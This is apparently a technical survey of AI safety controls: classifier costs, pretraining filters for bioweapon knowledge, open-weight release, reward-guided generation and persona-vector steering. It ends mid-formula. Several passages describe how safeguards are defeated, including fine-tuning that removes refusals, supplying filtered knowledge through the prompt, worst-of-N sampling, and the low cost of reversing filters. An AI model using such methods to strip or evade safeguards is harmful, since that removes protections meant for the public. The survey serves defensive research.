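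A company learns of false alarms quickly because the people affected complain. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interventions. A harmful request that slips through produces no complaint, so the company has to find the gap through its own testing or monitoring. It will therefore usually learn that a filter is too strict sooner than it learns that one is too loose.

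Anthropic also relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September, and expected about 60% fewer interventions in an average Claude Code session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction to a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write attacks that exploit them. The 60% figure therefore reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

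### Per-query cost against one-off cost

A classifier that reads a written policy takes little work to change. A trained classifier takes more work to change but less compute to run, and can need very little. Which one uses fewer resources overall depends on the number of queries between policy changes.

OpenAI's upper figure of 16% is a share of total compute. The addition to everything else is larger:

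0.16 / (1 − 0.16) = 0.16 / 0.84 ≈ 19%

Suppose, with invented prices, that answering a query costs $0.01 without any safety check, and that a trained classifier costs $2 million once, for expert time, data, training and testing. Policy reading then adds about $0.0019 per query, so $2 million would pay for policy reading on about 1.05 billion queries. At an overhead of 1%, or $0.0001 per query, it would take 20 billion queries for running costs to reach $2 million.

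A trained classifier also has running costs. If its overhead is 1%, it saves about $0.0018 per query compared with policy reading and pays for itself after about 1.1 billion queries. That takes 11 days for a service that answers 100 million queries a day. It takes about three years for one that answers a million a day, and its policy will probably have changed by then. If both services rewrite their rules and retrain every month, each spends $2 million a month on retraining, while the large one saves about $5.4 million a month in running costs and the small one about $54,000.

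The 16% was a maximum for some launches, so ordinary running costs may well be lower and the break-even point further off. The calculation also leaves out the effects of delay. For a company that has just discovered a dangerous gap, several weeks under the old rule could be far worse than paying for the extra computing.

Classifiers that read a written policy are also getting faster. Much of their running time goes to the reasoning they write out before giving a verdict. Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to do this reasoning in ten internal steps, without producing text, and it ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. *Jev-Guard* (2026) checks the actions of AI agents against a policy stored as an editable tree of rules, and a full review takes about 240 milliseconds. On 7,033 test cases it was 93.7% accurate, while a fine-tuned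 model that generates text was 93.4% accurate and took nearly nine times as long. Jev-Guard's accuracy was uneven, though. When it checked code for security flaws, it scored 96.9% on single functions and 50% on pairs of functions.

A company can also run a policy-reading classifier while its rules are still changing and then, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, train a small classifier on the resulting labels once the rules settle. The small classifier will copy any mistakes in those labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) offers a way to delay retraining. The method adds a light layer that uses a trained classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the company's policy, and reverses the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In the best case reported, the layer caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had been missing.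 The same estimates can also show when traffic has changed, without new labels. Engineers then update the added layer first and fine-tune the classifier only if that fails.

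## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

A safety classifier can stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, but the information may remain in the model. A developer can instead remove text about the subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Changing which text to remove requires pretraining again, but the effect is much harder to undo than safeguards developers add later.

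O'Brien and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests of the method in August 2025. They removed biology related to biological weapons from the pretraining data and measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but fairly harmless in itself, so the scores are only a proxy for how much a model could help with a real weapon.

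### Keywords, then a classifier

The full filter works in three steps:

1. A language model reads thousands of research papers that experts have marked as relevant, and extracts technical terms that rarely occur in general text. The final list had 6,178 terms.
2. Software searches every document in the pretraining data for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

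A "strong" version skips the third step and removes every document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of about 410 million web documents. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list found 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. The proportion of false alarms was probably higher in the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these false alarms because they preferred losing harmless text to missing relevant text. With a much less aggressive classifier setting, the three-step filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

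They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions, with some text repeated to keep the totals equal. Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
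| Keywords only (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two biology columns differ because a model can often guess a multiple-choice answer from the options. Three other models, shown only the options, all got the same 405 questions right, so the researchers dropped those questions from the first test. In the second test, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability. Filtering lowered the score on the second test to chance and hardly changed general ability. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the experiment could not show how well the filter would work on a model with expert knowledge.

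### Safeguards added after pretraining

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Post-training safeguards failed after at most a tenth as much retraining.

One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But it failed quickly when the researchers continued training the model, even on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The same training did not change the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

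O'Brien and colleagues argue that the difference arises because pretraining on the full text builds the knowledge into the weights, and post-training struggles to change it deeply. They quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training only has to remove the wrapper to restore those abilities, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

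Refusals are just as easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss before the company published its weights. They trained the model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general ability stayed intact.

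### Changing the filter

Filtering the data took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Pretraining one model then took about five days on 128 of them. The three-step filter accounted for only 0.83% of the arithmetic operations used in training, but it occupied the chips for much longer than that suggests:

- filtering: 1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 chip-hours
- pretraining: about 15,600 chip-hours

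By this measure, filtering added about 18%. Keyword searches run on ordinary processors, so the H100s were probably idle for part of the time.

The update time for a changed filter is the sum of several stages:

update time = filtering + pretraining + post-training + evaluation

The first two stages alone take about six and a half days for this small research model. On Olmo 3's schedule, a changed filter would take around eight weeks to reach users. By contrast, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in one evening.

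Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Trials on small models can give some warning, but they are only a rough guide because several studies have found that filtering affects large models more than small ones.

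Removing too much data is easier to repair than removing too little. The developer can train a missing subject back in, which Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expect to be reasonably efficient. But if a filter removes too little, the knowledge is already in the weights, and the methods for taking it out are fragile. This mistake also takes longer to notice because, as with a classifier that is too loose, nobody complains about it. A company that runs its own model can put a classifier in front of the model while it pretrains a replacement.

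### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model cannot recall the missing facts, but it can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 difficult biology questions based on summaries of research papers and asked models each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages.

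The filter has changed θ′ in p(y | x, c; θ′), but the missing knowledge can come back through c. Preventing this calls for a control that acts on each query, such as a classifier on live traffic that checks the retrieved documents and the answers. Circuit breaking also helped, because it made the models worse at using biology passages in the prompt. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both retrained the model and put the passage in the prompt.

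O'Brien and colleagues note that a search tool that can find dangerous text for a model can also find it for a person, so the model may add little. It may add more if it can explain a difficult paper or combine several. Filtering may also help a classifier detect misuse. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the background knowledge has to write out longer reasoning to work through a problem, which gives the classifier more text to judge.

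A provider that runs the model itself could use the gap to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, giving trusted users access to a database of the removed knowledge. Suppose that a laboratory developing vaccines has passed the provider's checks. When its staff ask a question, the provider's software retrieves relevant passages from the database and adds them to the prompt. Everyone else gets the same model without the passages:

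- general public: p(y | x; θ′)
- trusted users: p(y | x, c; θ′), where c contains the passages

The provider could grant or withdraw access to the database from one query to the next without any training, and could add new papers the day they appear. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the idea, and a model that relies on a few retrieved passages may well do worse than one that has learned the whole field.

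Rathi and Radford suggest instead giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both models from one pretraining run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the network only part of the time. The provider can then switch the module off for most users and on for approved ones.

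The experiments used a model with 800 million weights and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. One GRAM run replaced five separately filtered models and used a fifth of the training compute. With a subject's module switched off, the model was about as weak in that subject as a filtered model, and it resisted retraining about as well. However, the retraining test used only about half a million tokens, so it represents an attacker with modest means. GRAM is a training-time control, but the provider can switch its modules off at inference.

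### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents wastes a lot of text. A news article may contain one sentence about a disease, and the filter has to either keep the sentence or throw away the article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text, and the researchers then treated those tokens in one of two ways:

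- masking: the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them
- removal: a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model never sees them

The study measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, meaning how many times more pretraining compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model with the same loss on medical text. Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, so a lower loss on medical text means more medical knowledge. For the largest model, token filtering gave a slowdown of about 7,000. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other abilities.

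When researchers deliberately introduced labelling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text, but the model then loses more harmless ability too.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is weak evidence of how well filtering resists retraining. Rathi and Radford tested that resistance by comparing filtering with unlearning, a type of post-training that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing unlearning, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

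### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies, which they call propensities. Knowledge, in this sense, is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency is a way of responding that doesn't depend on any particular fact. For example, a model can insult someone using words it learned from polite text. Flattery, the fault in GPT-4o in April 2025, is also a tendency, so filtering documents by a list of technical terms would not have prevented it.

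To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion weights trained by Maini and colleagues, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining than the other. It was also much easier to get harmful answers from the filtered model by including examples of such answers in the prompt.

A model may need some experience of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards. The extra text gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, separate from other features. However, too much toxic text could make the models harder to steer. Some researchers therefore label harmful text during pretraining instead of deleting it.

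Filtering medical text out of pretraining data can make it harder to train a model to refuse medical questions, but Rathi and Radford found that this depended on the filtering method. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by token refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

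The paper's explanation for the good result is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is impossible with toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has seen the same words in innocent contexts. In a further test that supports this explanation, models trained on filtered data easily separated medical text from other text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical requests, but would find it hard to make it discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another.

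The evidence for the distinction is suggestive but not conclusive. O'Brien and colleagues describe the distinction as speculation. They compare models of different sizes that different teams trained with different filters. A cleaner test would filter a body of facts and a tendency out of the same data, then attack the resulting models in the same way.

Filtering pretraining data does not always reduce a model's knowledge as expected. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well.

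Deleting half of a dataset at random is much less likely to remove a fact than filtering out its subject. Suppose that a fact appears in 20 documents. If the developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance that all 20 disappear is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With a filter that finds 98% of relevant documents, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. The reused filters' small visible effect is harder to explain, because OpenAI gives no figure for how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues think that success may depend on such details of implementation. They add that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but less well for narrow topics within a field. They regard cybersecurity as an open question, because the knowledge needed for attack and defence is so closely linked.

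### The price of undoing a filter

Resistance to 10,000 training steps is less protection than it sounds, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They see the real obstacle as finding good text to train on. The researchers who built the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending more than $200,000, and text that is truly dangerous should be harder to collect. This suggests that anyone who filters data should keep the discarded documents private, since they contain much of what an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

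Protein language models show what happens when the removed data is easy to get. They learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from words, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

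The filter worked as intended, especially in the larger models. Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to assemble them. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. They also estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in the 6.9-billion-weight language model for less than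 $100.

Resistance also depends on how researchers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with about a billion weights, again with medicine as the subject to remove. They counted how much medical text it took to bring each model's loss on medical research papers down to that of an unfiltered model:

| Safeguard | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
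| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance up to 300 million. The two studies used different models and subjects, and they also measured resistance differently. A model can quickly reduce its loss on research papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer exam questions. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

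The last row describes a new method. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The method's advantage over plain filtering grew from about 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in their largest, with little loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Mixing deliberately false biology into the training text often raised their models' biology scores. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what the largest model read in pretraining, so an attacker with suitable text would still need very little computing.

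### Weights that anyone can download

People often call open-weight models open source, although most of their developers don't release the training data or code. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers inspect the model and lets hospitals or companies run it without sending their data elsewhere. It also changes which controls are worth having.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it chooses c in p(y | x, c; θ). Once it publishes the weights θ, whoever downloads the model chooses c, and the company's own controls no longer apply. The company can publish a classifier alongside the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but anyone else can leave it out.

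Developers also lose the ability to roll back a model once they release its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. The company withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, so a copy held by someone who prefers the old version will effectively never be updated.

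After a model's weights are released, being able to change a control quickly is of little use, and a slow control that stays in the weights becomes much more attractive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call pretraining filters one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It also warns against relying on filters alone, since a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A hosted service could use this method to give trusted users access, but no provider checks the prompts of people who download the weights, so any of them can use it.

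The developer also has to find and fix problems before release. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss by attacking its own model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), neither version reached the company's threshold for "High" risk. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Such a test covers only the attacks that were tried, and a cheaper or more effective method found a year later will work on every copy already downloaded.

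A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step that cannot be undone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have changed a prompt, added a classifier or withdrawn the model. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk, and no release for those above their highest threshold. If a model is found to exceed that threshold after its weights are public, the response depends on others, such as the websites that host model files, which can remove their own copies but not those on users' machines.

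## The same reward or steering vector used in generation or in training

A developer can use the same reward or steering vector while a model generates answers or while it trains. Comparing the two uses gives a cleaner view of how timing affects how quickly control can be changed and how long it lasts. Comparing a system prompt with a pretraining filter cannot isolate the effect of timing, because they also do different things.

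### One reward in two places

Developers rarely train a model to maximise reward alone, because it could drift towards whatever scores well and lose other abilities. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the original model's probability of answer y, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

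F(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily the divergence counts. This problem has an exact solution:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Z only rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it to r(y) = β ln( q*(y)/p(y) ) + β ln Z and substitute this into F. The terms in p cancel, which leaves

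F(q) = β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / q*(y) )

The remaining sum is the divergence of q from q*. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so no other model does as well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains the same proof, but its β is the inverse of the one used here.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 0.5. Since exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39, the unscaled values are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 7.39 ≈ 1.48 for B. Dividing by their total gives new probabilities of about 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. These are the optimal probabilities, and they give F ≈ 0.41. Always answering B would give the full reward, but the penalty would reduce F to about 0.2, the same as for the unchanged model.

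Reward-guided generation tries to sample from the same q* without changing the weights. It cannot compute q* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. One approach works token by token, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which adds a weighted reward to each token's log-probability. With a weight of 1/β, each step has the same form as the formula for q*. But the reward must then be computed on unfinished answers, and adjusting each token separately does not generally give whole answers their probabilities under q*.

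Another approach is to generate several complete answers and choose among them. In soft best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the software picks one at random, with chances proportional to exp(r/β). As *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) explains, this only approximates q*, which nobody can sample from directly except one token at a time. Ordinary best-of-N sampling is simpler and always returns the answer with the highest reward. In the example, the two methods return B with these probabilities:

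| Answers generated (N) | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The soft version approaches the trained model's 0.65, while best-of-N passes it and goes on to 1.

If the developer stops using the reward, reward-guided generation returns to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at the next query, while the trained model stays at 0.35 and 0.65. Further training without the reward would restore the original probabilities only if the penalty still measured divergence from the original p, rather than from the current model.

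The effect of training can also build up over repeated rounds. If the developer runs a second round with the same reward and β but uses the new model in place of p, the probabilities move to about 0.07 and 0.93. Reward-guided generation starts from the same p at every query, so its effect doesn't build up.

Some rewards can be used only in training, at least at first. Cursor's rewards for Composer come from programmers' reactions, which arrive after the model has answered. To use such a reward in generation, a developer would first have to train a separate model to predict those reactions.

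### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N generates and scores N answers for every query, so best-of-4 takes about four times the computing of a single answer for as long as it is in use. Training requires the extra answers only once, and the trained model then generates one answer per query.

Best-of-N also turns out to be a case of the formula for q*. Let C(y) be the chance that answer y beats another answer from the same model to the same prompt. If ties are negligible, best-of-N returns y with probability

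N · p(y) · C(y)^(N−1)

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others (C = 0.9) becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely, and one that beats half of them becomes half as likely. Since C^(N−1) = exp((N−1) ln C), the best-of-N distribution is q* for the reward ln C and β = 1/(N−1). A developer can therefore train a model to reproduce best-of-N while generating only one answer. BoNBoN, which *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) discusses, does this approximately.

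Sampling needs many tries to find a rare answer. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), N has to exceed 1/p(y) for answer y to be likely to appear. B in the example needs more than 5 tries, but an answer with a probability of one in a million needs more than a million. Reinforcement learning starts with the same problem, since it can only reward answers that the model produces. But each update makes a rewarded answer more common, so the next round has more examples to learn from.

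Neither method protects against a bad reward. Suppose that 1 in 100 answers contains a flaw, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. Best-of-4 would return a flawed answer about 4% of the time, and best-of-100 about 63%. Training against the same reward would also make the flaw more common. To make the flaw less common, a developer using best-of-N can lower N at the next query, whereas a trained model needs a rollback or more training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) nevertheless proves that properly tuned best-of-N achieves the optimal win rate under mild conditions on the model and the reward. Win rate is how often a method's answers beat the original model's in a direct comparison.

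### Training for the way the model will generate

If a product will use best-of-N anyway, training should take that into account. Suppose model A always writes answers that score 0.7, while model B writes answers that score 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half. A has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. But the best of four answers from B averages about 0.87, because all four are poor only one time in sixteen. Ordinary training on single answers would favour A, even though B is better for that product.

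Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, prove that a developer can correct this mismatch by changing only the reward. For any method of generating answers, some transformed version of the reward makes ordinary KL-penalised training produce the best model for it. Their practical procedure has three steps:

1. Replace each answer's raw reward with its rank u, the share of 100 answers from the original model that it beats.
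2. Transform u to suit the generation method. For best-of-4 they use exp(10u), which puts most of the weight on the very best answers.
3. Train as usual with the transformed reward.

They also used the procedure for defence. An attacker who sends the same request many times and keeps the most harmful answer is using worst-of-N sampling, so a defender needs the model's worst answers to be acceptable. The transformed reward for this case penalises the lowest-ranked answers most.

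In tests on Google's PaLM 2 models, the method raised best-of-4 win rates over the best existing training methods by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. Against worst-of-4, it gained up to 5% for harmlessness. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model that agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so these gains are modest evidence of what people would prefer.

The best transformation depended on N. For best-of-2, exp(5u) did better than exp(10u), though both beat the existing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. A developer who changes N after training therefore loses a little performance but doesn't have to retrain the model. *Compute Aligned Training* extends the approach to other ways of using several answers.

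### One dial for both places

The strength of a reward can also be adjusted after the fact. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, start from an original model p and a model q that someone has already trained with a reward. They blend the two with a number λ:

q_λ(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ

This is equivalent to training with β/λ instead of β. In the example with answers A and B, λ = 0 gives back the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, λ = 0.5 gives 0.60 and 0.40, λ = 1 gives 0.35 and 0.65, and λ = 2 gives 0.07 and 0.93. In practice, mixing the two models' scores one token at a time approximates the blend.

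A developer can fix λ in training by teaching the original model to imitate the blend. Zhu and colleagues did this in 200 steps. Their original was a small reasoning model, and they blended it with a version that other researchers had trained for 3,800 chip-hours to reason well and more briefly. With λ = 1.5, the resulting model solved 41% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the original and 37.5% for the other researchers' version, and used 37% fewer tokens than the original. With λ = 10, it used 51% fewer tokens, but its score fell back to about 30%.

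To keep λ adjustable during generation, the method adds a copy of the model's bottom layer and trains only that copy. The model then processes each query twice, once with the extra layer and once without, and mixes the scores. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the win rate on a test of chat quality rose from 14% at λ = 0.5 to 24% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 2. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a higher λ lowered the score on the second turn of conversations from 7.5 to 5.6 out of 10. The training data contained only single-turn conversations.

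Zhu and colleagues mention the flattering version of GPT-4o as a reason to want such a dial. Setting λ to 0 is an instant rollback, and a value in between is a partial rollback, which a change of weights does not offer. But the dial scales everything in the extra layer together, so it could not have removed GPT-4o's flattery while keeping the improvements from the same update. The dial also doubles the memory the model needs for text it has already processed, and slows the model down.

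### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, or a tendency to make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract one:

1. A language model answers questions chosen to bring out the trait, under a prompt that tells it to show the trait. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that don't show it.
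2. The same procedure produces answers under prompts that call for the opposite.
3. The model to be steered reads both sets while software records its activations and averages them over all the answer tokens, separately for each layer.
4. For each layer, the vector v is the average for the trait minus the average for its opposite.

The developer can then subtract v from the activations while the model answers.

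The other option, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait while fine-tuning on data that would teach the model that trait, then removes the vector afterwards. This can reduce how much of the trait the model learns. As a simplified example, suppose that imitating the data requires moving the activations 3 units along v. Without steering, training builds all 3 units into the weights. If the developer supplies 2 units during training, the weights only need to supply 1, and only that 1 remains once the vector is removed. If the developer supplies 4, the weights learn to push 1 unit the other way.

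Measurements by Grant and colleagues partly support this explanation. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, training on malicious answers normally pushed the activations further along the trait's direction, and adding the vector reversed the push. When the researchers deleted that part of the training signal, preventative steering weakened but still worked, so it must have other effects.

On the most malicious data, a judge scored the fine-tuned model 91.7 out of 100 for malice without steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same length made almost no difference. The method could also repair a model that already had the trait. After further training on the malicious data, the model scored 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

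But steering also interfered with harmless learning. When the training data was written entirely in capital letters, an unsteered model learned to write 99% of its text in capitals, and a steered one only 51%. Stronger steering prevented the malice almost completely but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two places directly. They taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, which also made it hallucinate more. They then chose the strength of each method so that hallucination fell back to its original level:

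| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Vector subtracted in generation | 37% |
| Vector added in training, then removed | 79% |

Subtracting the vector during generation also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering did not. A plausible reason is that the model represents stating a newly learned fact and making something up similarly, so suppressing one during generation also suppresses the other.

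In this experiment, using the same vector during training did much less damage than subtracting it during generation, and nothing had to be applied at each query. But if a developer discovers a trait after release, preventative steering requires another round of fine-tuning, whereas subtraction can start as soon as the vector is ready.

### Refusals that capability tests missed

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) examines what preventative steering changes besides the target trait. The team fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. Earlier tests had mainly measured the target trait and general ability, and this study added three tests of whether the models refuse harmful requests.

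By the usual measures, nothing much had gone wrong. Coherence (whether the answers make sense) was flat or rose slightly. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths for any one model and trait. But refusals changed, in some cases enormously. On HarmBench, one of the three safety tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded moved as follows between no steering and the strongest steering:

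| Model | Hallucination vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer on this test but did little to reduce hallucination. At the strongest setting, the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination rate was above 96%. Part of the explanation is probably that the hallucination data had itself made the models refuse less often, and the vector counteracted that.

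The safety tests also gave conflicting results, so a developer relying on any one of them would have misjudged the change in safety. With the sycophancy vector, the largest model ended with the same HarmBench score it started with, became slightly safer on a second test, and answered 59% of unsafe prompts on a third, up from 42%.

Preventative steering leaves such side effects in the weights, and they can get through a release process that doesn't test for them, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

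The audit is weaker as a comparison between generation and training. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time, but they tested preventative steering against fine-tuning that raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. Subtraction brought every trait below 6% and usually kept the answers coherent, but this was an easier task. They didn't test refusals under subtraction, so the audit cannot show which use of a vector damages safety more. Each result comes from a single training run, without margins of error, and they chose the steered layer in the largest model by scaling from the smaller Qwen model instead of searching for the best one.

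How well preventative steering works also seems to depend on how a developer applies it. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and only partly suppressed hallucination, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer and brought it back to its starting level. The two studies used different training data too, so the number of layers may not fully explain the difference.

### Writing a steering direction into the weights

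A developer can also make steering permanent without training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with a direction for short answers. Many of a model's layers compute their output as W·z, where W is a table of weights and z is the list of numbers coming in. To strengthen the direction d by a factor a, software can adjust the output at every query, or it can replace W once with

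W′ = W + a · d dᵀ W

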